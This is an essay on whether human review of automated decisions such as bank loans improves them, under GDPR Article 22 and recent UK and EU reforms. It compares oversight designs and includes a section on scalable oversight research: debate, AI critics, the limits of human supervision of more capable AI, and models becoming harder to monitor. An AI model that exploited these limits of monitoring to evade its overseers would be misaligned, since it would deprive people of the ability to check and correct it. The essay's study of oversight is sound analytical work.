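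It is fair to blame a reviewer only for mistakes he had a real chance to prevent, and this requires the power to refuse the system's recommendation. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how restricting people's choices affects their sense of responsibility. Its 274 participants oversaw a delivery drone in ten emergencies. Software blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each person with six, four, two or one of the original actions.

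People who had only one action available felt less responsible for a crash than those who had more. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six, which suggests that a choice between granting and refusing a loan can be enough for the officer to feel responsible, if both options are real. He does not have that choice if his manager reverses every loan he grants against the score. However, people in the experiment made better decisions only when the software left them a single action, so preserving their choice meant losing that improvement.

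The officer also needs time and information. Faas and colleagues note that moral responsibility typically requires contributing causally to the outcome and understanding the situation well enough. If the bank allows five minutes per file, the manager who set that limit should answer for mistakes the officer would have caught with a phone call he had no time to make. If the bank does not tell the officer that the score is unreliable for people who recently became self-employed, it is unfair to blame him for trusting it in their cases.

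Finally, the reviewer needs protection when he makes a reasonable decision that turns out badly. The bank should judge him by what he could have known and whether he examined it, not by whether he followed the system. It would then not blame him for carefully agreeing with the system or carefully overriding it, even if he proved wrong, but it could blame him for ignoring a letter in the file. This removes his incentive to agree or disagree just to protect himself.

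Such protection is difficult to apply because people judge a decision differently once they know its result. The jurors knew the patient's brain had been bleeding, and a manager who investigates a default knows the customer did not repay. The bank could ask another officer to assess the file without telling them the outcome. It would also have to accept some losses without punishing anyone, which may be hard after an expensive default.

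If the officer has this protection and enough power, time and information, he can fairly be held responsible for not reading a payslip, but not for an error that nothing available to him could have revealed. For such an error, the bank would have to name the people who approved the system and chose its threshold.

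## Should the law still require a human who makes decisions less accurate?

In the earlier example, the loan officer's overrides raised the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 115 per 1,000. Requiring him to review every file would therefore add 65 wrong decisions per 1,000, so defenders of that requirement need a reason other than accuracy.

### What a human is for

The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what the person is supposed to do there. They list nine roles. The table applies their list to the bank, and its last two columns separate judging better than the system from having the power to overrule it, since the two are easy to confuse.

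| Role | What the loan officer would do | Must he judge better than the system? | Must he be able to change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or a poor fit with an unusual case | Yes, on the files he overrides | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the process when the system breaks down | Only better than a broken system | Yes |
| Justificatory | Give the customer reasons for the decision | No | No, if he knows the real reasons |
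| Dignitary | Hear her and treat her as a person | No | Disputed |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | No | Yes, or the blame is unfair |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody is looking after human values | No | Yes, if it is to be more than a show |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No | No |
| Warm body | Keep a job that software would otherwise take | No | No |
| Interface | Help her deal with the system | No | No |

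Only the corrective role requires the officer to judge better than the system when it is working normally, so most of the roles remain even if the system is more accurate. But several of those don't require him to decide anything. He could explain a refusal or help the customer correct her data while the software made every decision. Such roles are therefore poor arguments for Article 22's requirement that a human have real influence over the outcome.

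The dignitary role is the hardest to classify. The bank could employ a sympathetic person to listen to every customer, with no authority to help. Most people would probably find that more insulting than a letter from a computer. If being heard means that what a customer says might matter, dignity requires the listener to have some power to change the result.

Human decisions, however, are often undignified. A Polish job seeker who got a five-minute interview in 2014 met a human who didn't have time to hear her. If an officer goes against the system's advice and refuses a loan to a customer who would have repaid it, the customer may not feel that the officer's involvement honoured her.

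### Individual justice and mercy

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns defends human judgement on different grounds. He appeals to individual justice, the idea that someone should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. A scoring system cannot do this because it works by generalising from earlier borrowers. More data will let it compare the customer with people who resemble her more closely, but her score will still be based on those people. Binns concludes that only human judgement can serve individual justice.

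The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer had raised the main difficulty years before, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that supposedly individual judgements also rest on generalisations. An officer believes a customer's letter because such letters are usually true. If he has no other reason, he is making the same kind of prediction as the system but with less data.

But the officer may be deciding what the bank can fairly count against a customer. Take the customer who missed two payments while she was in hospital. If the bank's records show that people like her default as often as anyone else with two missed payments, her letter should not change the prediction. An officer who grants the loan because he thinks it wrong to hold an illness against her is not claiming to predict better than the score.

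If the score correctly puts her chance of repaying at 80%, his answer costs the bank an average of 400 euros on the loan, using the earlier figures. The override will look bad in the records, and it is bad by the bank's own measure.

The bank could instead write a rule that the system must ignore payments missed during a hospital stay. Every such customer would then benefit, not only those whose file reached a kind officer. This seems to me the better solution wherever the bank can foresee the problem. Binns's argument is strongest for cases nobody foresaw, which will still arise even with a better predictor.

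Mercy is harder to turn into a rule, because a rule that guaranteed it would make it an entitlement. Courts and benefit offices have long had some discretion to show it. Mercy suits a bank less well, because the loan officer is being generous with the bank's money and a loan the customer cannot repay does not help her. Discretion to show mercy also leaves officials free to act on prejudice, and most of the bail judges described earlier gave far too much weight to factors such as race.

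### A right to a good machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines four possible justifications for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about individuals, and harmful effects on others. He finds that none of them supports a general right to a human decision. He proposes instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court and that would also cover due process, privacy and discrimination.

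Scores are calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often the predicted outcome happens. If the bank's system gives 100 customers a score of 80%, about 80 of them should repay. If only 60 do, the system is wrong about them as a group, and a court could establish this from the bank's records without deciding whether any particular customer was reliable.

Huq's proposal puts the duty on the organisation, which can correct the system itself. An officer who suspects that the score is too harsh on the self-employed can help only the few whose files he sees, whereas recalibrating the system helps all of them. The proposal also avoids the wrong decisions that human involvement would add. Huq writes about the American state, but this part of his argument also applies to private lenders.

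Calibration alone is a weak standard. If 90% of all applicants repay, a system that gives everyone a score of 90% is perfectly calibrated but useless. The right would also have to require that the score distinguish between people.

It also doesn't settle which errors matter. Imagine 100 loan applicants from each of two towns, and a system that gives each applicant either a 95% or a 60% chance of repaying. These estimates are exactly right in both towns, and the bank lends only to people with the higher score. In the first town 80 applicants get the higher score, and in the second only 40 do. Among applicants who would have repaid, the bank refuses 12 of 88 in the first town (14%) and 36 of 74 in the second (49%). An applicant who would have repaid is therefore more than three times as likely to be refused in the second town, although the system is calibrated in both.

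Better engineering will not usually remove this conflict. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that, except in special cases, a score cannot be calibrated for two groups and also balance its errors between them. A loan officer who reviews one file at a time is badly placed to choose between these goals, which supports Huq's position, but a person still has to make the choice.

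The customer may also have a complaint that isn't about calibration. The bank refuses everyone with a score of 80% because it needs 90% to break even, yet four in five of those people would have repaid. The system made no mistake about them, and no officer could have identified which ones would default. They object to the bank's threshold, and to a way of lending that refuses 80 reliable people because 20 others would default.

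### Justify the system before using it

Ben Green, who researches government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues from the failures of human oversight rather than the virtues of machines. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input.

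He finds two flaws in these policies. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies require, for the reasons that the experiments on overrides and automation bias illustrate. Second, because the policies are written as if people can, they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial tools. An agency criticized for its algorithm can answer that an official always makes the final decision, and the official then takes the blame for the tool's mistakes.

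Under Green's alternative, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the tool only with approval.

For the bank, the first stage would mean testing the officers and the system together before launch. If the officers' review raised the number of errors from 50 to 115, the bank could not cite that review as a safeguard. The second stage fits a private lender less easily, though a financial or data protection regulator could take the public's place.

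Green and Huq are both skeptical of human review, but they would often disagree about what to do instead. Huq would let a good machine decide. Green would have many agencies stop using the algorithm, because some decisions may be unsuitable for one however well it predicts. A very accurate system reduces Green's concern about flawed tools but increases his concern about reviewers.

The best reply to Green is that approval comes too early to help a particular person. No regulator who examined the bank's system in January could know that a clerk would merge two customers' records in June. Institutions can also rubber-stamp, and a committee that has approved 20 systems may read the next file as carelessly as a tired officer does. In the Austrian AMAS case, the data protection authority intervened before general use, but the resulting five-year dispute outlasted the project. Early justification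 can stop a bad system, but people still need a way to get individual decisions corrected.

### When nobody can check the answer

AI safety researchers have raised a more general doubt about human checking. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led an OpenAI team on controlling future systems, wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues likewise argued in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that if a system writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, people will not be able to tell reliably whether the code is safe.

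These researchers were writing about how to train AI systems when the trainers cannot tell good answers from bad ones, not about Article 22. They did not conclude that people should give up control. They wanted better methods, including scalable oversight, which is research on how people can judge the work of more capable systems, often with AI help. Still, their argument is awkward for a law that relies on one person reading one file. If they are right, the check will weaken as the systems improve, even though the procedure and the signature stay the same.

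Borrowers eventually repay or default, so a bank can learn how good its credit system is, at least for the people it lends to, even if no officer can follow the calculation. A society can't test a system's advice this way when the question has no later outcome to compare it with.

Defenders of Article 22 can answer that the law requires a human mainly to restrain institutions such as banks, rather than to make their decisions more accurate. A warrant similarly restrains the police even when they have the right suspect. In 1990 the European Commission was worried about the power of institutions that decide from a person's "data shadow", and that power grows as the data shadow becomes more accurate.

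A human reviewer restrains an institution in some ways. If an officer needs 12 minutes per file, 1,000 decisions take 200 hours of paid work, whereas software can make a million decisions for little more than it costs to make a thousand. An organisation that has to pay staff to review each file has some reason to make fewer intrusive decisions. Its employees can also object, resign or tell a journalist.

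I find this the most convincing defence of the requirement, but it isn't enough to justify it. An officer who agrees with the score on every file restrains nobody, and reviewing files takes time whether the decisions are good or bad. He also has to understand enough to notice an abuse. If the bank adjusted its system to favour customers who tend to pay late fees, an officer who saw only a score and a list of plausible reasons would help carry out the policy without knowing it. He could object without predicting repayment better than the system, but only if he knew what the system was for. A direct ban on such uses, with inspectors who could examine the system, would probably restrain the bank more.

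### What legislators have chosen

The UK has gone furthest towards allowing fully automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed significant decisions to be solely automated even when none of the three grounds in the old Article 22 applies. A British bank can now rely on its legitimate interests, a much more flexible basis than contractual necessity or explicit consent. The stricter rules still apply to special categories of data, such as health data.

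In return, the bank must tell the customer about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she wants it. In the EU, the bank's decision can be unlawful if the officer's involvement turns out not to be meaningful. In Britain, the bank mainly owes the customer these safeguards, so it has less reason to pretend that a person made the decision, but also less reason to have a person make it.

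The European Commission proposed a smaller change in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, and the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the wording. Under the proposal, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if it meets one of the same three conditions as before. The Commission added that a decision can be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

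The addition matters more to a lender than the switch from a prohibition to a permission. A loan officer can always decide on a loan, so if a human alternative makes automation unnecessary, a bank can hardly ever use the contract ground. The Commission's wording would remove that obstacle. The accompanying recital gives legal certainty as the reason. Under the recital, a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive one, a test that compares automated solutions only with each other.

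EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, also objects to moving away from a general ban. The Commission's text would keep the customer's right to human intervention, so the danger is that controllers may take that right less seriously once they no longer have to justify automation.

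The governments' first compromise, in February 2026, left out the Commission's change, but part of it later returned. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, the presidency reinstated an amendment to Article 22 while preserving the prohibition, the limited exceptions and the language of a right, and moved the point about contracts into recital 38. The next version, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, keeps the recital's statement that a controller may automate a decision even though a human could also take it.

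| Text | Starting point | Does an available human rule out the contract ground? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | Prohibition with exceptions | Disputed |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Permission with conditions | No, under the Article itself |
| Council draft, February 2026 | As today | As today |
| Council drafts, April and May 2026 | Prohibition with exceptions | No, according to a recital |
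| UK law since February 2026 | Permission for most data | The bank no longer needs that ground |

A recital guides the interpretation of a law but does not bind as an article does, so a court could still interpret "necessary" strictly. The explicit statement of what the legislators meant would make that harder. The May compromise therefore gives lenders most of what they wanted, although it takes the form the critics asked for.

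A group of governments led by Germany asked for more time in June, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), and the Council did not settle its negotiating mandate until 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes the mandate's changes to the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reports, but mentions no change to automated decisions. A return to the permission the Commission proposed would have stood out, so the governments have probably stayed close to the May compromise, though a news summary cannot prove it.

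The European Parliament is not due to settle its position until February. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft from the civil liberties committee would strengthen privacy protections. A joint draft from the civil liberties and industry committees in June largely preserves the early draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published on 19 November, the association behind the French Uber drivers' complaints joined a coalition urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification.

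Elsewhere, EU legislators have strengthened the requirement for human involvement. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Uber could not exempt itself from that rule by showing that its software detected fraud better than its investigators.

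Neither the British law nor any of these versions of Article 22 makes the permission depend on whether the system is more accurate than a person. A bank with a mediocre scoring system faces the same conditions as a bank with an excellent one. Huq's central idea has so far had little influence on this part of the law.

### How much accuracy, and whose choice?

Much of the argument about Article 22 concerns facts, such as whether reviewers improve decisions. But even if everyone agreed that a particular officer made decisions worse, they would still disagree about values. Someone who follows Huq would give up no accuracy merely to have a human decide, while someone who follows Binns would give up some but would have to say how much. Five extra errors in 1,000 might be acceptable for the sake of individual justice, but 65 would be harder to defend. I know of no defender of the right who has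 named a figure.

How much accuracy is lost also depends on what the law asks the human to do. An officer who reads every letter and departs from the score only for a strong reason may slow the bank down without making its decisions less accurate. Human involvement and accuracy conflict most under rules that treat frequent overrides as proof of independence.

One way around the disagreement is to let the customer choose, as parts of the law already do. The exception for explicit consent lets her accept a machine's decision, and the right to human intervention lets her ask for a person afterwards. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, goes further for loans. If the bank's assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing, she can ask for an explanation, give her point of view and request a review. She has these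 rights even if an officer took part the first time, because the automated processing need not be the sole basis.

Letting customers choose human review after the decision creates a bias, since those who got their loan will not ask for a second opinion. Suppose the system refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants, and a sympathetic officer grants 30 of them loans on request. If each had an 80% chance of repaying, the bank would lose 12,000 euros on average, or 15 euros for each of the 800 customers the system approved. Nobody has asked those customers, but they might think this a reasonable price for knowing that a person would hear them too.

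Letting the customer choose before the decision would be more even-handed, but she would need to know how the options compare. The bank would have to tell her, for example, that its system is wrong about 5% of applicants and its officers are wrong about 15%. Some people would still want the officer, perhaps because they think their circumstances are unusual, and some of them would be right. The bank could also undermine the choice by charging for an officer's decision or making her wait three weeks for one, because somebody who needs the money by Friday will then consent to the automated decision.

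How far the law respects a person's choice of a less accurate human should depend on whom a mistake would harm. A patient who prefers a less accurate doctor mostly risks her own health, which adults are generally allowed to do. A borrower shares the risk with the bank and, through what it charges, with other borrowers. A defendant who wants a lenient judge rather than a more accurate algorithm to decide on his release would be risking other people's safety, so his preference cannot settle the matter.

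## Which kinds of review could still change outcomes for the better?

The loan officer whose overrides raised errors from 50 to 115 per 1,000 was second-guessing the system's predictions, which is the task he does worst. The bank could give him a different task or more help with this one.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These figures don't show what the checkers look at or how often they find a mistake. Five ways of organising the check differ widely in which mistakes they can catch and in whether they involve a human in every decision.

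### Checking the facts and leaving the prediction alone

The officer confirms that the credit record belongs to the applicant and compares the income and debts the system used with her payslips and bank statements. He also checks that the bank tested the system for this kind of loan and customer, and that nobody broke the bank's procedure, for instance by entering her health data without her consent. If he finds nothing wrong, he follows the score.

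He can do this without being good at predicting repayment. Suppose 10 of the system's 50 errors per 1,000 files come from wrong data that the customer's documents contradict. If he corrects six of them and reverses one correct decision, 45 errors remain. The gain is small, but six of his seven overrides were right, well over the half needed to raise accuracy.

He can't catch the other 40 errors, because the system either drew the wrong conclusion from correct data or lacked a fact that no document contains. His attention may also fade if mismatches are rare, so the bank would have to plant some to check whether he is still looking.

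Software can do much of this work too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a tool that flagged everything would also have scored well. Still, the result suggests that a bank could have software compare the payslip with the system's data while the officer looks for what is missing from the file.

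This arrangement involves the officer in every case before the decision, but it could still fail the ICO's draft criteria if he can only correct a figure and rerun the system. That would be little more than data entry, which does not count as meaningful involvement. To be safe, the bank should let him stop a refusal and decide the loan himself when he finds a problem.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

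Here the officer reads the file and records his own decision, with a reason, before he sees the system's recommendation. If the two differ, he goes back to the file, compares the system's reasons with his own and makes the final decision.

The officer's first answer is useful even if he is the weaker judge, because his disagreements with the system help reviewers find its errors. Suppose the system is right on 95% of files and the officer on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 files, they disagree on 230. The system is right on 190 of these and the officer on 40, so fewer than a quarter of the files contain 40 of the system's 50 errors.

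The bank ends up with 200 errors if he insists on his own answer every time, and 50 if he always defers to the system. If he overrules the system on only 20 files, where he can point to a fact he has checked, and is right on 15 of them, errors fall to 40. In practice, he and the system would make some of the same mistakes because they rely on much of the same data, so fewer of the system's errors would show up as disagreements.

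German breast-screening centres have used a version of this arrangement on a large scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered about 460,000 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists read each woman's images, and each could use AI software if they chose. If a radiologist using the software found nothing suspicious in images it had rated highly suspicious, it showed an alert and the radiologist had to reconsider.

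Radiologists saw these alerts for 2,233 women and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected more than half, so they were not simply deferring to the AI. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, and the share of women called back for further tests did not rise.

The radiologists decided when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The second radiologist might also have caught some of the 204 cancers without an alert. The first reading was not fully independent either, because the software had already labelled the least suspicious images "normal" and the absence of that label was a hint. More importantly for the bank, the study compared radiologists with and without AI, so it does not show that they improved on what the AI would have done alone.

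A bank could also have a second officer settle disagreements between the AI and the first reviewer, because the second officer would have no earlier answer to defend. In ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, radiologists never saw the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that an examination with a high enough AI score went to a joint conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it, and that this worked better than conventional reading.

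Having the officer decide first takes time, but it fits the legal criteria better than the alternatives. He considers the data in every case, before the decision, and has a real say in it. He loses that say if the bank tells him to accept the system's answer whenever it differs from his own.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

Reading every file is wasteful if the system can flag its doubtful recommendations. Under selective review, a recommendation takes effect automatically if the system's confidence is above a threshold. The officer decides the rest, along with files unlike those in the system's training data.

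This requires the system's confidence to be calibrated, meaning it matches how often the system is right. The officer must also do better than the system on the files he receives, even if he is worse overall.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Google DeepMind in which both conditions held. An AI and paid online participants judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and counted how often it reached the same verdict.

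The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual participants 75.1%, and a majority vote of several participants 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote for just those sentences, 15% of the total, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, even though the vote was less accurate than the AI across all sentences.

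The researchers picked a threshold that worked especially well on these same sentences, which probably inflates the result a little. A bank would also assign one officer to each file, not a panel. But in a later round, individuals working alone still got 69.3% of the doubtful sentences right, so the advantage did not depend entirely on voting.

Where to set the threshold depends on costs as well. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) traces the idea to a rule by Chow for when a classifier should decline to answer, and adds the cost of review and the expert's own error rate. In a simple version, let *u* be the chance that the system is wrong on a file, *e* the chance that the officer would be wrong, *r* the cost of his review and *L* the cost of a mistake. Review pays when:

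*u* > *e* + *r*/*L*

Suppose he is wrong on 20% of such files, a review costs 30 euros and a mistake costs 1,000 euros. The bank should then send him only the files on which the system has more than a 23% chance of being wrong. As the system improves, fewer files will pass that threshold, and eventually none may.

In lending, a score can be uncertain in two ways. The system may give an applicant an 80% chance of repaying because four fifths of thousands of similar borrowers repaid. Nobody can tell whether this applicant will be among those who repay, so a loan officer has little to add. The system may also give 80% to someone unlike anyone in its records, such as a recent immigrant with no local credit history. An officer who can read her foreign bank statements may then have information the system lacks. The bank should therefore send officers unusual applications as well as those with scores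 near its threshold.

An officer who judges these files better than the system will reduce the total number of errors, as with the self-employed applicants in the earlier example. Errors on ordinary files will remain, including some of the most avoidable ones. For example, if the system has counted another customer's missed payments against an applicant, the data will look ordinary and the system's confidence will be high.

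MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial described earlier, tested a form of selective review. The software sent images with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, so every woman still had a human reader. Sánchez reports that screening with this system caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, and was equally good at clearing healthy women.

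Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a more radical version, in which nobody reads the 57% of examinations that the AI labelled normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. This version would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found among the 154,891 examinations labelled "normal" in the AI group. To find those cancers, the radiologists called back 1,905 women.

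The law treats the two versions differently. If the bank's officer decides 100 unusual files and the system decides the other 900, those 900 are solely automated decisions, for the same reason that the ICO rejects spot checks. The bank therefore needs a legal ground for them in the EU and must provide the safeguards in Britain.

A bank could follow MASAI instead and have one officer read the ordinary files and two read the unusual ones. But the ordinary readings might become too brief to count as meaningful review. In the German study, the median reading took 16 seconds for images labelled normal and 30 seconds for those without a label. A trained radiologist may be able to examine an image in 16 seconds, but an officer can't read a loan file that quickly.

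### Review at the customer's request

A bank that automates the first decision can still bring in a person afterwards, under the safeguards in Article 22(3) of the GDPR or Article 22C of the UK GDPR. The UK safeguards also include information about the decision.

How useful the review is depends on what the person is told about the decision. The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that a loan applicant might need to know what data the system used, what period the data covered and which risk factors it identified. An applicant who learns that the bank counted two missed payments in March can show that they were not hers. If the bank tells her only that she did not meet its criteria, she has to guess what evidence to send.

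When a bank customer requests a review, a trained reviewer with the authority to change the decision considers the original data and anything the customer adds. The bank has one month to act on the request, and can take two more if the case is complex. The ICO says a spot check can't replace this process, because the customer must start it.

The reviewer contributes by receiving facts that the system never had, so he doesn't need to predict better than the system from the same information. Customers also tend to ask for a review when they think something has gone wrong, so he spends more of his time on files where a mistake is more likely.

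There are few figures on how often such reviews change decisions. The ICO wants organisations to monitor the outcomes, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. However, neither Article 22 nor Article 22C requires organisations to publish the results.

Even a published reversal rate would need careful reading, because it depends on which refusals are counted. Suppose 20 of 200 refused customers request a review and the officer reverses eight refusals, which is 40% of the decisions he saw but only 4% of all refusals. If seven of the eight customers repay and one defaults, his reviews correct seven errors and add one, reducing the system's 50 errors to 44. We can learn little from these reviews about the 180 customers who never asked. They probably had weaker grounds on average, but some may not have known they could ask.

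Customers also choose which facts to send. A customer with a good explanation for two missed payments will write to the bank, but so may one who has invented an explanation. The letter should change the officer's mind only if he can check the explanation, for example against a hospital's discharge record.

A refusal is still solely automated if a human reviews it only on request. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also requires review without a request when a law enforcement body withholds the safeguards, for instance to protect an investigation. The body must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Ministers can add to the safeguards that ordinary organisations must provide, so they could presumably require similar reviews of refused loans.

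### Giving the reviewer an AI assistant

If the officer can't judge the system's work on his own, another AI might help him. Much of the research on scalable oversight is based on this idea.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that an equally capable opponent can expose a lie more easily than the liar can defend it. A simpler method is critique, in which a second AI looks for flaws in the first one's answer and the judge checks them. At the bank, one system might recommend refusal while another lists the weaknesses in that recommendation.

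Researchers usually compare these methods with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for its answer. This setup is closest to the officer's present position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, human judges made many mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it essentially unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started below 50% partly because the researchers had recruited about equal numbers of people with true and false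 beliefs about each topic.

The best result came from combining several people's answers after a debate and giving confident answers more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. With only about 100 people in each condition, the final nine-point gap between debate and a single adviser could be due to chance.

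Debate improved the participants' accuracy, but they were still wrong more than four times in ten afterwards. Five AI models answered the same kind of question correctly 85% to 93% of the time before reading any arguments, so someone who wanted only the right answer would have done better to ask one of those models.

Critiques have helped weaker AI models judge the work of stronger ones. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one AI solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five combinations of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference for the other two.

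The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what it wrote. In one combination where the critic did not help, reviewers examined correct verdicts and found that judges had done their own checking in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Judges relied on the critic's word instead. A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

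The best format may depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had AI advisers work through their disagreement together instead of competing. The weakest AI judges did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse.

A human reviewer's accuracy also depends on what the assistant shows them. In the DeepMind experiment, Jain and colleagues gave participants different kinds of help with the sentences on which the AI was least confident. Seeing the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall.

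Showing participants search results and quoted evidence worked better without the AI's verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. Using these assisted answers for the doubtful sentences raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. But once participants had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and the most complete form of help made them perform worse. A bank that copied this approach would have its assistant find the relevant page of the bank statement without giving a verdict, and would need to test periodically whether even that still helped.

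AI-written criticism also contains mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewers. However, the humans' points were correct 92.3% of the time, and the AI reviewers' rate was 6 to 10 percentage points lower. At the AI reviewers' rate, an officer who receives ten objections to a refusal should expect one or two to be wrong.

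Most of these tasks have answers that somebody can look up or test, such as whether a program passes its tests. On the day a bank decides on a loan, nobody can check whether the applicant will repay it, and if the bank refuses, nobody may ever find out. Questions of value, such as whether to hold an illness against a customer, have no answer that anyone can look up or test.

Part of a loan file resembles the experiments because the officer can check it himself. If a critic objects that the system used the wrong income, he can look at the payslip, much as a judge can run a program on the example that a critic says will break it. He usually can't check claims about how similar customers behave, whether they come from the critic or from the system's own explanations. AI help is therefore most promising for factual mistakes that a careful officer might have found himself with enough time. Checking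 the system's reasoning may become harder, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Does the officer decide, or does the critic?

If the critic objects to 30 refusals in a month and the officer reverses all 30, he is no longer deferring to the scoring system but may be deferring to the critic.

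The experiment with AI critics shows how easily this could happen. In the three successful combinations, the judges checked the criticism but ended up about as accurate as the critic, with final scores within three points of the critic's. If that were also true at the bank, the bank could let the critic overrule the scoring system directly and save the officer's salary.

The reviewer still makes the decision if he opens the payslip, sees that the critic is right and reverses the refusal for that reason. In that case, he would have rejected the objection if the payslip had shown the income that the system used. If he reverses the refusal because the critic is usually right, he is deferring to the critic as he used to defer to the score. The bank could check which he is doing by including a few false objections and seeing whether he accepts them.

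A second system can improve decisions even without a human, because different systems make different mistakes. In Litvak's test, the pooled systems caught 22 more errors than the best one alone. This is a reason to buy another system, but it does not make the officer's involvement meaningful, and it gives him two systems to understand instead of one. If both learned from the same repayment records, they may also make the same mistake, and he would probably take their agreement as confirmation.

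### What each arrangement would catch at the bank

The table applies the five arrangements to mistakes the bank's system might make. It assumes that the officer does his part carefully.

| The system's mistake | Checks the facts | Decides first | Reviews unusual cases | Reviews on request | Has an AI critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It used an income that the payslip contradicts | Yes | Probably | Only if it flags the file | Yes, if she asks | Yes, if the critic reads the payslip |
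| It counted a namesake's missed payments, and nothing in the file shows this | No | No | No | Yes, if she asks and can prove it | No |
| It is unreliable for people who recently became self-employed | He can notice the risk but not correct the score | If he judges them better | If it flags them and he judges them better | Only if she supplies useful new facts | If the critic judges them better |
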